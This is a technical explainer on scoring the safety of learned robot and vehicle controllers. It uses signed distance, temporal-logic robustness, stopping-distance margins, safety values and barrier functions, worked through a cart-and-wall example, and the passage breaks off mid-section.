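# Measuring the safety of learned controllers: distance to forbidden states, Signal Temporal Logic robustness and violation probability

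## What is being measured: controllers, forbidden states and test runs

A controller is a rule that turns measurements of a machine into commands for it. Cruise control, for example, reads the car's speed and sets the throttle. Engineers traditionally derive such rules from the physics of the machine. A learned controller, often called a policy, is instead trained on data and is usually a neural network. Learned controllers now fly drones, steer cars and move robot arms.

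People who deploy such a machine want to know how likely it is to do harm, and how badly. The usual approach is to run the controller many times, in simulation or on hardware, and score the recordings. Some scores measure how close the machine came to a state it must never enter. Others measure how well a recording satisfies a rule that specifies times, or use many recordings to estimate how often future runs will break the rule. All of these scores use the same few definitions.

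### The feedback loop

Control engineers call the machine and its physical surroundings the plant. The plant's state is the list of numbers that describes its condition at one moment, such as the position and speed of a cart on a track. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) describes the control loop in its simplest form. The controller computes a command from the current state, the plant moves to a new state that depends on the old state and the command, and the cycle repeats.

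Real loops are messier, because sensors have errors and the world pushes back. Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, write the loop as two equations:

y(t) = g(x(t), w(t))

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(y(t)), v(t))

Here x(t) is the state at step t and y(t) is the measurement, which depends on the state and on sensor noise w(t). The controller u turns the measurement into a command. The function f computes the next state from the current state, the command and a disturbance v(t), such as a gust of wind or a slippery patch of floor.

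Each command changes the next measurement, so a small mistake at one step alters the inputs at every later step. A network can therefore do well on a fixed list of test inputs and still steer the machine into a forbidden state, so tests should run the network and the machine together in a loop.

### Forbidden sets, runs and requirements

The forbidden set contains every state that breaks a safety constraint. For a cart that must not hit a wall, these are the states in which the cart touches the wall. The set can also depend on several quantities. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) uses a cruise-control benchmark in which a state is forbidden when the gap to the car ahead is smaller than 10 m plus 1.4 times the following car's speed in metres per second. At 20 m/s, any gap below 38 m is forbidden. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso,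 Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives an aviation example in which two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same moment.

The choice of forbidden set is not always obvious. A robot arm has to touch things to do its job, so its forbidden set can't include all contact. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sets a ceiling of 200 newtons on contact force, based on a safety standard for robots that work beside people. The paper presents this ceiling as a stand-in for use in simulation, not as a certified limit.

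A run is one recorded execution of the loop, a sequence of states x(0), x(1), ..., x(T). A requirement is a rule that each run either meets or breaks. The simplest requirement is that no state in the run belongs to the forbidden set. Other requirements involve time. In an example from Corso and colleagues, a vehicle must come within 10 feet of its goal at some point in the next 100 seconds. This requirement has to be checked over a run because no single state can break it. Signal Temporal Logic is a formal language for writing such requirements.

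Runs of the same controller differ because the starting state, the surroundings and the noise vary. The tester draws these from a probability distribution called the test distribution, which Corso and colleagues note can come from expert knowledge or from data. The violation probability is the chance that a new run from this distribution breaks the requirement, so it depends on both the controller and the distribution. For example, a cart that never hits the wall on a dry floor may hit it often on a wet one.

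### A cart and a wall

One small example will serve throughout. A cart approaches a wall. It travels at up to 4 m/s and can brake at 2 m/s², which means that each second of full braking takes 2 m/s off its speed. A sensor records the distance to the wall once a second:

| Time (s) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to wall (m) | 5.0 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.2 |

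If a cart slows as it nears a wall and then backs away, whether that run was safe depends on which of three questions the tester is asking.

A run can be scored by how close it came to the forbidden set. In this run, the cart's smallest recorded distance from the set is 0.5 m, so it stayed out. Cleaveland and colleagues score runs this way, giving a model car a score of 1 if its closest distance to a wall is 1 m. Signed distance also covers runs that enter the forbidden set, by giving them negative scores.

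*How well did it meet a timed rule?* Suppose the cart may come closer than 1 m to the wall but must be at least 1 m away again within one second. At 3 seconds it is 0.8 m away, and one second later 0.5 m. The run breaks the rule even though the cart never touches the wall.

A tester can learn almost nothing from one run about how often a controller will fail. Suppose the controller in the table makes 1,000 more runs, and the cart stops half a metre from the wall in 990 of them and hits it in the other 10. The tester could not have predicted those collisions from the run in the table. A different controller that always stops the cart 5 cm from the wall would look alarming when judged by distance, but it would never cause a collision. To draw conclusions about future runs from counts like these, the tester needs a confidence bound, which accounts for chance variation in the runs sampled.

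### Why testers sample runs

A proof that no permitted start ever leads to a forbidden state would be better than a sample. Schilling and Zimmermann proved that no algorithm can settle this question for every neural network controller. They built a network that carries out one step of a two-counter machine, a minimal model of a computer, and paired it with a plant that only passes the network's output back as its next input. Running this loop runs the machine's program, and the loop reaches a particular state if and only if the program halts. No algorithm can decide in general whether a program halts. The result holds even for networks with three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers.

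That result concerns loops that may run forever. Practical tools consider only a fixed number of steps and compute an enclosure, a region that contains every state the system could reach in those steps. If the enclosure does not overlap the forbidden set, the system is safe for those steps. If they overlap, the result is inconclusive, because the enclosure also contains states the system cannot reach.

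The tools are improving, but they remain confined to small systems. Akinwande and colleagues call scalability "the central obstacle". They compared six tools on 12 standard problems with between 2 and 12 state variables. Their own tool did best, solving 10. In four of those 10, the requirement does not hold, and solving meant computing the enclosure. None of the six tools could solve a quadrotor problem with 12 state variables over 50 steps.

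Their braking car is more relevant because it resembles the cart. Its state is just two numbers, distance and speed, and its motion follows simple linear equations. But its controller is hard to verify because it works from camera images. Earlier researchers had divided the possible states into 10,000 cells and tried to find a collision or prove safety in each. They could do neither for 3,868 cells. The new method settled 1,116 of those and left 2,752 open. Even the successful proofs apply to a model in which a second neural network generates the images in place of the camera.

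Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) observe in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* that methods of this kind depend on highly accurate, deterministic models and have worked mostly on small simulated robots. Many verification tools also accept only fairly simple networks, while the strongest robot policies increasingly use transformers and other large architectures.

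Sampling avoids most of this. The tester can treat the controller as a black box, and needs only a way to run the system and record what happens. Corso and colleagues conclude that this is often the only feasible option for large, complex systems. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) write in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* that industry uses sampling widely because it scales, but that it cannot give formal guarantees. A thousand runs without a violation make a high violation probability implausible, but they do not rule out a collision in the next run.

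### Why reward and success rate do not measure safety

Average reward, a number often reported for learned controllers, is not a reliable measure of safety. Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, and designers often discourage collisions with a penalty. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that even with a penalty of −100, an agent may choose to collide if it expects more reward elsewhere.

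Suppose a fast controller for the cart earns 10 points in every run, loses 100 points in a collision and collides once in a hundred runs. It averages 9 points per run, more than a cautious controller that earns 8 points per run and never collides.

Researchers in safe reinforcement learning therefore record harm separately, as a cost, and set a limit on it, usually on the average cost per run. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that such a limit does not guarantee that every run stays within it. For example, a cart that makes no wall contact in nine runs and hits the wall ten times in the tenth would meet a limit of one contact per run on average. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, use a stricter test, which requires the average cost of the worst 10% of runs to stay within the limit.

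Task success has a different weakness because it usually depends on where the machine ends up, and the harm may happen on the way. In *SafeStage*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a robot arm that must put a coffee can on a plate while a bottle leans on the can. When the arm moves the can, the bottle falls, but the usual check still records a success. They tested four policies and found that runs that completed the task frequently also broke a safety requirement.

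Luo and colleagues built their tasks around hazards, so this result is not very surprising. Fan and colleagues found the same gap on ordinary benchmark tasks. Fifteen policies that completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks still broke a safety requirement in 18–28% of runs. Some of these violations are due to the tasks or the thresholds rather than the policies, since on one kitchen task every successful run of every policy broke a requirement. Task success is somewhat informative about safety but a poor substitute for measuring it directly, as 58% of failed runs were unsafe, compared with 22% of successful ones.

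In *Successful but Unsafe*, Pham (2026) gave navigation robots a guard that steps in before likely collisions. In the usual simulator setting, where a robot that hits an obstacle slides along it, the guard raised the share of collision-free successes by 4.1 to 12.4 percentage points but did not change the overall success rate.

A low violation rate can also mislead. A cart that never leaves its starting point will never hit the wall, and Luo and colleagues warn that a policy can look safe because it rarely acts, or because it fails before it reaches the dangerous part of the task. In the kitchen tests by Fan and colleagues, a policy called π0 had the fewest unsafe successes of nine policies, at 12.3% of runs, partly because it completed only 32.4% of them. Counts also leave out severity, and π0 had the worst score for the severity of its violations.

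### What changes when the controller is learned

These definitions do not refer to the controller's internals, so a tester can score a run without knowing whether a formula or a neural network produced the commands, and can compare the two by the same measures. The two kinds of controller differ in how much a tester can justifiably conclude from a given set of runs.

Take a hand-written rule: brake fully once the wall is nearer than 4.5 m. An engineer can read it and work out what it does. If the cart stops in time from 4 m/s, it will also stop in time from 3 m/s on the same floor, so one test covers many cases. A neural network offers no such shortcut. Its design is millions of numbers that nobody can read as a braking rule, and good results at 3 m/s and 4 m/s leave open what happens at 3.5 m/s. Failures can sit in small, irregular pockets between successful tests. (Large conventional controllers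 with many special cases can have pockets too, so this is a difference of degree.)

Learned controllers are also sensitive to inputs unlike their training data. Manganaris and colleagues list this among the main weaknesses of learned controllers, along with poor interpretability and vulnerability to adversarial inputs designed to cause errors. The problem often appears when a controller is used outside simulation. Cleaveland and colleagues cite earlier work on their model car, in which neural network controllers verified in simulation could still perform poorly in the real world. So for a learned controller, the choice of test distribution matters at least as much as the number of runs.

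## Measuring distance to the forbidden set

The cart's smallest recorded distance to the wall was 0.5 m. A tester can use that number to work out which other runs would also have been safe. The result depends on how the tester defines distance, and the recorded figure needs correcting for sensor error and for the gaps between readings.

### The score of a run and its guarantee

Call the forbidden set F. The signed distance of a state x is

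sd(x) = the smallest ‖x − y‖ over all states y in F, if x is outside F

sd(x) = −(the smallest ‖x − y‖ over all states y outside F), if x is inside F

where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between two states. A cart half a metre short of the wall has signed distance 0.5, and a simulated cart that has sunk 0.2 m into the wall has −0.2. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, build the same quantity from the permitted set, with positive values inside it. The numbers agree, but anyone who feeds a forbidden set into their formula will get every sign reversed.

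The score of a run is its smallest signed distance:

ρ = min over t of sd(x(t))

If a tested run x has a positive score ρ, then any run x′ that stays less than ρ away from it at every instant is also safe. If x′ entered F at some time t, x′(t) would be a forbidden state less than ρ from x(t), so sd(x(t)) would be less than ρ. This is impossible because ρ is the smallest signed distance in the tested run.

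Every run that stays inside a tube around the tested one, with the score as its radius, is therefore safe. Similarly, if a run is 0.2 m inside the forbidden set at its worst moment, any run less than 0.2 m away from it at that moment is also inside. Cleaveland and colleagues prove a related result that is often easier to use. If two runs never differ by more than Δ, the score of one is at most Δ below the score of the other.

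A plain pass or fail result leaves out how close a signal came to breaking a rule. Fainekos and Pappas plot two signals that both obey a rule about rising again after a drop. One only just obeys it, and fails when a little noise is added.

The guarantee concerns the path another run takes, but not how large a disturbance would produce that path. Suppose the floor slopes slightly and adds 0.1 m/s² towards the wall. If the controller does nothing about it, after 4 seconds the cart is ½ × 0.1 × 4² = 0.8 m closer to the wall than it would be without the slope, which is more than the 0.5 m margin. In *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-Time Systems*, Das, Monir and colleagues (2026) define resilience as the largest disturbance under which every run from a given start still meets its requirement. One run's score is not enough to calculate resilience, so finding it takes a model of the plant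 or more tests.

### Choosing the state, the norm and the scale

These choices hardly matter for the cart. The wall is forbidden at any speed, so the nearest forbidden state has the same speed and zero distance to the wall, and the signed distance is just the gap between the cart and the wall. It is still better to leave speed out, because including it restricts the tube to runs whose speed also stays close to that of the tested run, which weakens the guarantee with no benefit.

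On a machine with a complicated shape, the part that hits something may not be the part the tester tracks. A common method is to compute the signed distance at many points on the body. *Manifold-Guided Motion Planning for Tight Assemblies* (2026) notes that one negative value means a collision, but the absence of negative values shows safety only on the assumption that the points are dense enough. If every part of the surface lies within 1 cm of a checked point, the tester can replace that assumption with a correction by subtracting 1 cm from the smallest value found. No part of the surface is closer to the obstacle than the result.

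The choices matter a great deal when the forbidden set mixes quantities. Take the cruise-control rule from the previous section, under which the gap must be at least 10 m plus 1.4 times the speed in m/s. A car at 20 m/s with a gap of 45 m has 7 m to spare. Its distance to the forbidden set depends on how the tester measures it:

| How the tester measures distance | Distance to the forbidden set |
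|---|---|
| Gap only, with speed held fixed | 7.0 |
| Straight-line distance, in metres and m/s | 4.1 |
| Straight-line distance, in metres and km/h | 6.5 |
| Largest change in either quantity, in metres and m/s | 2.9 |

All four numbers are correct, but the guarantee is different for each. The 7.0 applies only to changes in the gap. The 2.9 means that the gap and the speed can each change by any amount less than 2.9 units, even in the worst combination, without breaking the rule.

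A norm turns the difference between two states into one number. The Euclidean norm gives the straight-line distance, and the infinity norm gives the largest change in any single quantity. *Learning-to-Fly* (2020), which trains a collision-avoidance system for drones, states the tube guarantee in the infinity norm. The infinity norm suits a machine whose sensors each have a separate error limit, because the tester can compare each limit directly with the score. The Euclidean norm suits position in space better, because the direction of the axes is arbitrary.

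The two middle rows differ only in the unit for speed, which shows how arbitrary a mixed distance can be. No single conversion between metres and metres per second is correct, but one reasonable choice is to divide each quantity by the amount it typically varies between runs. If gaps vary by about 2 m and speeds by about 0.5 m/s, the car above is 3.3 typical deviations from the forbidden set, which is at least interpretable. The tester should fix the scales before looking at results, since a different choice can change which of two controllers looks safer.

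### Raw constraint values are not distances

Programmers usually define a forbidden set with a function h that is positive in permitted states and negative in forbidden ones, and it is tempting to report the value of h as the margin. Hart (1994), in *Sphere Tracing*, a paper on computer graphics, gives two formulas for the same ball of radius 1:

h₁ = x² + y² + z² − 1

h₂ = √(x² + y² + z²) − 1

Both are zero on the surface and negative inside it. At a point 3 m from the centre, h₂ is 2, the true distance to the surface, and h₁ is 8. Multiplying h₁ by 1,000 would raise the margin to 8,000 without changing the ball.

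A limit on how steeply h changes makes the raw value usable. The function has Lipschitz constant L if

|h(x) − h(y)| ≤ L · ‖x − y‖

for all states x and y in the region of interest. Let y be the point on the edge of the forbidden set nearest to x. There h(y) = 0, so |h(x)| is at most L times the distance from x to the edge. Dividing by L gives

distance to the edge ≥ |h(x)| / L

Within 3 m of the ball's centre, h₁ has a slope of at most 6, so a value of 8 guarantees a distance of at least 8/6, or 1.3 m. The true distance is 2 m. For the cruise-control rule, the spare gap has a slope of √(1 + 1.4²) = 1.72 everywhere. Because the edge of the set is a straight line, dividing the spare gap of 7 m by 1.72 gives the exact distance, shown as 4.1 in the table.

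Overestimating L only makes the guaranteed distance smaller than it could be, but underestimating L makes the guarantee false. A tester who estimates L by taking the steepest slope among sampled states can only err by underestimating it.

The same division applies to whole runs. Akella, Badithela and colleagues (2023), in *Lipschitz Continuity of Signal Temporal Logic Robustness Measures*, use a score and its constant L to build a tube around one good demonstration. Any run whose largest deviation from the demonstration is no more than the score divided by L also meets the requirement. The function their proof uses for a basic condition doesn't work as a margin on its own. It is minus the distance to the set where the condition holds, which has L = 1 but is zero at every permitted state, so it gives every safe run a tube of zero width. A useful margin has to keep growing as the state moves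 further into the permitted set.

Some distance functions now come from neural networks. The networks in *1-Lipschitz Neural Distance Fields* (2024) have L = 1 by construction, so their output never exceeds the distance to the surface they represent. If that surface is 3 cm from the real one, the tester still has to subtract 3 cm. Pei (2026) proves in *Witnessed Boolean Contracts* that a function can have the right sign everywhere and an arbitrarily small error in its value, even though its direction of steepest increase runs almost parallel to the nearest surface instead of straight away from it. This would mislead anyone who used the function to decide which way a robot should retreat, but it would not affect a score based only on the value.

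### Combining several constraints

Most machines have more than one thing to avoid. If touching any obstacle is a violation, the forbidden set is the union of the obstacles, and the distance to it is the distance to the nearest one. For a robot among round obstacles, Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, subtract each obstacle's radius from the distance to its centre and use the smallest result as the margin. They also cap the margin at a fixed value, so every state far from all obstacles gets the same number. The cap does not change which states are safe, and it stops large open spaces from dominating an average.

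The minimum is exact only outside the obstacles. Suppose two forbidden zones on a track cover 0–3 m and 2–5 m, and a cart is at 2.5 m. It is half a metre from the nearest edge of each zone, so the minimum gives −0.5. But each of those edges lies inside the other zone, so the nearest permitted position is 2.5 m away. Pei analyses how such hidden edges make the distance too small. A tester can ignore this effect when checking only whether runs were safe, but ranking violations by depth will underrate those in the overlap.

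Other rules forbid a state only when several conditions hold together. In the aviation rule quoted earlier from Corso and colleagues, two aircraft are too close only if they are within 500 feet horizontally and within 100 feet vertically. For these rules, the tester takes the maximum of the margins by which the state clears each limit. Two aircraft 800 feet apart horizontally and 500 feet apart vertically clear the limits by 300 and 400 feet, so the maximum is 400. The true distance to the forbidden set is √(300² + 400²) = 500 feet. Hart proves that the maximum never exceeds the true distance in such cases, so it never overstates the safety margin.

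This safety carries over to longer combinations. Akella and colleagues show that the minimum or maximum of two functions has a Lipschitz constant no bigger than the larger of their two constants. Combining true distances this way therefore keeps L = 1, however many obstacles the formula includes. *ICAD* (2026), a method for reconstructing engineering designs, uses this to rule out a whole block of space from the value at its centre. The same paper also shows why a distance needs to be reliable far from the surface. Its formula for shapes swept along a path is exact close to the surface, but its slope has no limit further out, so a large value there does not guarantee that the surface is far away.

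Constraints in different units are harder to combine. Suppose a robot arm is 0.05 m from a person and 20 newtons below its force limit. The minimum of the two margins is 0.05, so the distance sets the score. If the tester records the distance in millimetres, the margins are 50 and 20, and the force sets the score. Dividing each margin by a reference amount removes the dependence on units, but the tester still has to choose the scale. I am inclined to prefer separate scores unless a single number is necessary. The same difficulty appears inside STL formulas.

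### Corrections for sampling

The cart's sensor took one reading a second, and the cart can travel 4 m in that time. Every instant of the run lies within half a second of some reading, so the cart was never more than 2 m closer to the wall than the nearest reading suggests. If m is the smallest reading, v the top speed and h the interval between readings, then

true smallest distance ≥ m − v · h/2

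For the recorded run this gives 0.5 − 2 = −1.5 m, so the recording does not rule out contact. Between the readings of 0.8 m and 0.5 m, the cart could have driven into the wall and backed away, which takes only 1.3 m of travel, or about a third of a second at top speed. With ten readings a second, the same smallest reading guarantees a distance of at least 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 m throughout the run. For a smallest reading of 0.5 m to rule out contact, the interval between readings must be shorter than 0.25 seconds.

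If the obstacle also moves, v has to be the highest speed at which the two can approach each other. If a person walks towards the cart at 1.5 m/s, v is 5.5 m/s, and the guarantee at ten readings a second falls to about 0.22 m.

No analysis of the readings can replace the speed limit because, as Hart points out, a function can always drop to zero and return between samples, however closely they are spaced. Drawing a curve through the readings does not give a bound either. Straight lines between the cart's readings give a smallest distance of 0.5 m, while a parabola through the last three gives 0.48 m. *Temporal Logic Robustness for General Signal Classes* reports that the choice of curve can change a computed score significantly, in some control tasks by enough to make the difference between a successful flight and a crash.

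If the cart cannot accelerate away from the forbidden zone at more than a, the correction for slow sampling shrinks to a · h²/8, which is 0.25 m for 2 m/s² and one reading a second. This smaller correction is valid if the zone starts at a painted line, but not if it starts at a solid wall, because a collision pushes the cart back much harder than its motor can and so exceeds the assumed limit.

Fainekos and Pappas (2007), in *Robust Sampling for MITL Specifications*, prove a version for requirements with timing. They subtract from the sampled score the most the signal can move in a full interval between samples. For a rule that only forbids certain states, subtracting half that amount is enough. In one example the signal changes by at most 3 units per second and the samples are 0.2 seconds apart, so it can move up to 0.6 between samples. The sampled score is 0.7428, which is greater than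 0.6, so the continuous signal meets the requirement. A score of 0.5 would have been inconclusive, and the signal would have needed faster sampling. They warn that using a single bound on the signal's rate of change for the whole run can be very conservative.

### Corrections for measurement error

If every recorded position is within e of the true one, the true distance at each reading is at least the recorded distance minus e. Both corrections apply together:

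true smallest distance ≥ m − v · h/2 − e

For a smallest reading of 0.5 m and a top speed of 4 m/s, the guaranteed distances are:

| Interval between readings | Exact position | Position error up to 0.05 m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | none (−1.50 m) | none (−1.55 m) |
| 0.25 s | none (0 m) | none (−0.05 m) |
| 0.1 s | 0.30 m | 0.25 m |
| 0.01 s | 0.48 m | 0.43 m |

An error in the wall's position on the map can also change the measured distance by up to the size of that error. A clock error can change it by up to the error multiplied by the top speed.

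The formula needs a hard limit on the error, which many sensors don't have. If the errors follow a bell curve, the tester can choose an e that covers, say, 99.9% of readings, but the result then holds only with a probability that shrinks as the run gets longer. Averaging many readings does not remove a constant offset.

The score should come from a separate measuring system or from the simulator's record of the true state, because a fault in the controller's sensor can both cause a collision and hide it. Suppose the cart's range sensor reads 0.5 m too long. The controller brakes late, and when the cart touches the wall, the logged distance is still 0.5 m.

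### What the distance leaves out

The score depends on a single moment. A cart that comes within 0.5 m of the wall for an instant gets the same score as one that stays there for a minute, even though the second cart spends far longer where a gust or sensor fault could cause a collision.

The minimum distance also doesn't depend on the order of the readings. Shuffling the cart's six readings would leave it at 0.5 m, so it cannot show whether the cart got back to 1 m within a second of coming closer than that. Checking any rule about deadlines or sequence requires a different kind of score.

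A negative score is also a poor measure of harm. A solid wall stops the cart at its surface, so the signed distance is close to zero whether the cart arrives at 0.2 m/s or at 4 m/s, even though the faster collision has 400 times the energy. Impact speed or contact force is a better measure of severity, and the tester has to record it separately.

For a moving machine, the most serious omission is speed and direction. A cart half a metre from the wall and moving at 0.1 m/s can stop with almost all of that distance left. At 3 m/s towards the wall, braking at 2 m/s², it needs 3²/(2 × 2) = 2.25 m to stop, so it will hit the wall. If the recording ends while the cart is still half a metre away, both runs score 0.5 m. Distinguishing them requires a margin that accounts for speed and braking.

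## Margins that account for speed, braking and future control

Two carts are each 3 m from the wall, one approaching at 1 m/s and the other at 4 m/s. A cart with speed v and braking rate b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop. With b = 2 m/s², as before, that is 0.25 m for the slow cart and 4 m for the fast one. The slow cart can stop with 2.75 m to spare, while the fast one will hit the wall even if it brakes immediately.

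### Time to collision and stopping distance

Time to collision, the distance divided by the closing speed, is the simplest way to account for speed. It is 3 seconds for the slow cart and 0.75 seconds for the fast one. The calculation assumes everything keeps its current speed and direction, so it ignores braking.

A fixed threshold for time to collision is hard to choose because the minimum safe value depends on speed and braking. The cart can stop in time only if its distance is at least v²/(2b), which means a time to collision of at least v/(2b). That is 0.25 seconds at 1 m/s and 1 second at 4 m/s. A car at 30 m/s needs 1.9 seconds if it can brake at 8 m/s², and 7.5 seconds on ice, where it can brake at only 2 m/s². Time to collision is also infinite when the closing speed is zero, so a car driving 1 m behind another at the same speed gets the best possible score. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues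 (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, include time to collision among the criteria that reflect only the present moment and can fail in violent manoeuvres.

A better margin for the cart subtracts the stopping distance:

m = d − v²/(2b) while the cart approaches the wall, and m = d otherwise

The slow cart has a margin of 2.75 m and the fast one −1 m. The negative margin can be used to calculate the impact speed. The fast cart is 1 m short of the distance it needs to stop, so it hits the wall at √(2 × 2 × 1) = 2 m/s even if it brakes fully.

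The braking rate b has to be one the tester can rely on. If a wet floor halves b to 1 m/s², the margin for a cart moving at 3 m/s, 3 m from the wall, falls from 0.75 m to −1.5 m. A delay before the brakes act reduces the margin by a further v times the delay, which is 0.8 m for a delay of 0.2 seconds at 4 m/s.

The new margin often leaves the score of a complete run unchanged. While the cart approaches the wall and brakes no harder than b, the margin can only fall or stay level, because full braking uses up distance exactly as fast as it shortens the stopping distance. The margin is lowest when the cart comes to rest, where it equals the distance. So if a run ends with the cart safely stopped or backing away, the smallest stopping-distance margin equals the smallest distance. The two differ if the recording ends while the cart is still approaching the wall. The stopping-distance margin also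 shows when a crash became unavoidable, because it turns negative at that moment.

### The safety value

The formula for the cart is simple because the cart has only one sensible way to escape. A car can also steer and a drone can climb. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, handles such cases by asking what the smallest future margin will be if the machine does its best from now on. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, define this safety value by the equation

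V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over actions u of V(f(s, u)) }

Here ℓ is a margin function such as signed distance, and f(s, u) is the state that follows s under action u. The maximum selects the action with the highest future value. The minimum keeps the smallest margin along the resulting path, so moving clear after a collision does not raise the value. If V(s) is negative, the machine will enter the forbidden set whatever it does.

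The equation is easiest to follow backwards. Take the fast cart under full braking, in steps of half a second, and let the simulated cart pass through the wall:

| Time (s) | Speed (m/s) | Distance ℓ (m) | Safety value V (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3.00 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 | −1 |
| 1.0 | 2 | 0.00 | −1 |
| 1.5 | 1 | −0.75 | −1 |
| 2.0 | 0 | −1.00 | −1 |

In the last row the cart has stopped with a margin of −1, so the safety value V is −1. One row up, V is the smaller of that row's margin, −0.75, and the −1 from the row below. Repeating this comparison up the table gives V = −1 in the first row, where the cart is still 3 m from the wall. Full braking gives the maximum because softer braking would leave the cart closer to the wall and faster at every step. The slow cart stops 2.75 m from the wall after half a second of braking, so its V is the smaller of 3 and 2.75, which is 2.75.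 In both cases V equals the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance.

The equation has more than one solution. For example, V = −100 everywhere satisfies it, provided no margin is below −100. The correct value is the largest solution. A computer can find it by starting with V = ℓ and repeatedly applying the right-hand side, with each application accounting for one more future step.

Methods that learn V usually change the equation instead, with a discount factor γ slightly below 1:

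V(s) = (1 − γ) ℓ(s) + γ min{ ℓ(s), max over u of V(f(s, u)) }

This version has a single solution, but it overestimates safety because every step mixes in some of the current margin. Suppose a machine's margin will stay at 3 for the next 100 steps and then unavoidably drop to −1. The true value is −1, but with γ = 0.995 the discounted value is +0.58, so a state that leads to certain failure appears safe.

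### The best control and the controller under test

V describes the best possible control, whereas a test concerns one particular controller π. The value under that controller leaves out the maximum:

V^π(s) = min{ ℓ(s), V^π(f(s, π(s))) }

A cart is 3 m from the wall and moving towards it at 3 m/s, with a controller that starts to brake only when the wall is 2 m away. Stopping takes 2.25 m. Under the best control the value is 0.75 m, but under this controller it is −0.25 m and the cart hits the wall at 1 m/s. As Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, the states from which a given controller stays safe always lie inside the set from which some controller could stay safe.

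If V is positive at the start of a failed run and V^π is negative, the controller is at fault. If both are negative, no controller could have passed. The choice of test distribution therefore matters, because if V is negative for 2% of the starting states, every controller will have a violation probability of at least 2%.

V^π is much easier to compute than V. In a simulator without randomness, the tester runs the controller from s and records the smallest margin, which is the score of the run. Computing V requires searching over everything the machine could have done.

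Disturbances complicate both values. A cautious definition assumes that the disturbance is always as harmful as possible, as *MADR* (Teoh, Tonkens and colleagues, 2025) does. If a slope can add up to 0.5 m/s² towards the wall, the cart is guaranteed only 1.5 m/s² of braking, and the value at 3 m and 3 m/s falls from 0.75 m to zero. This result does not depend on how likely the slope is.

### Control barrier functions

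A safety value can also correct a controller's commands during operation, usually through a control barrier function. *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree* (2019) calls a set forward invariant if a system that starts in it stays in it. A control barrier function defines a set that the right commands can make forward invariant.

Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, use a version for systems that move in steps. A function B qualifies if no forbidden state has a positive B and if, in every state s, some action u satisfies

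B(f(s, u)) ≥ α B(s), with 0 ≤ α < 1

B can therefore shrink by no more than a fixed proportion per step, so if it starts positive, it never becomes negative. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) proves the corresponding result for continuous time. A tester can refute a proposed barrier function by finding a single state in which every action breaks the inequality.

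The cart's distance to the wall fails this test because it is still positive at 10 cm and 4 m/s, a moment before the cart hits the wall. The safety value passes wherever it is zero or more. By its defining equation, V(s) is never greater than the best V(f(s, u)), so at least one action keeps the value from falling. V is also never greater than ℓ, so a positive V rules out a forbidden state. In a doomed state, the inequality would require a negative value to rise, which may be impossible. Several researchers therefore impose it only where the value is at least zero, which is enough to keep the safe set invariant. The same argument applies to V^π, whose safe set is smaller.

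A filter based on a barrier function picks the permitted action closest to the one the task controller proposed. Suppose the cart is at 3 m and 3 m/s, where V is 0.75 m, and its controller proposes coasting. After 0.1 seconds of coasting, V would be 0.45 m. With α = 0.5, V must be at least 0.375 m, so the filter allows coasting. With α = 0.9, V must be at least 0.675 m, so the filter brakes at about 1.5 m/s². A higher α makes the filter step in earlier and more gently. Many filters are cruder and leave the commands alone until V is almost zero, then switch to the safest action available.

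### The cost of an exact value

The standard exact method stores V on a grid of states. With 100 grid points per variable, the grid has 10,000 points for the cart's two variables and 10²⁴ for a drone's twelve. Teoh and colleagues put the practical limit at fewer than six variables.

For larger systems, researchers train a neural network to satisfy the equation for V at sampled states. Teoh and colleagues report that this training converges slowly and inaccurately. They improve it by simulating many action sequences from each sampled state and training the network to match the best outcome. Their method beat earlier ones in simulation, and they ran it on drones and a humanoid robot.

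Jiang and colleagues learned a safety value from recordings of extreme driving. A swerve that clears an obstacle can still spin the car, so their margin covers both collision and loss of stability. They divide each part by a typical size and combine the two with a smooth version of the maximum. Positive values mean danger, and the smooth maximum is never below the true one, so the smoothing can only overstate the danger. On slippery surfaces, both in simulation and with a real car, their controller reached its goal more often and kept larger margins than the alternatives.

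The direction of an error matters more than its size, because a value that is too high makes the machine respond too late, while one that is too low makes it more cautious than necessary. Jang and Xiao want a network that never overestimates the value, so that every state it rates as safe is safe. They build this requirement into the network and its training because their obstacles change during use and there is no time to check the value for each new scene.

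A negative learned value is also weaker evidence than a negative exact one. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) note in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* that the network estimates what its own learned fallback controller can achieve. A better controller might still avoid failure. One can test learned values by starting the fallback controller from many states with positive values and counting the failures, each of which shows that the network overestimated the controller's safety from that state.

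### Margins learned from camera images

So far the state has been a short list of known quantities, and someone could write a formula for the margin. When a robot arm guided by cameras lifts an open bag of sweets, the state is no longer such a list, and there is no obvious formula for the distance to a spill.

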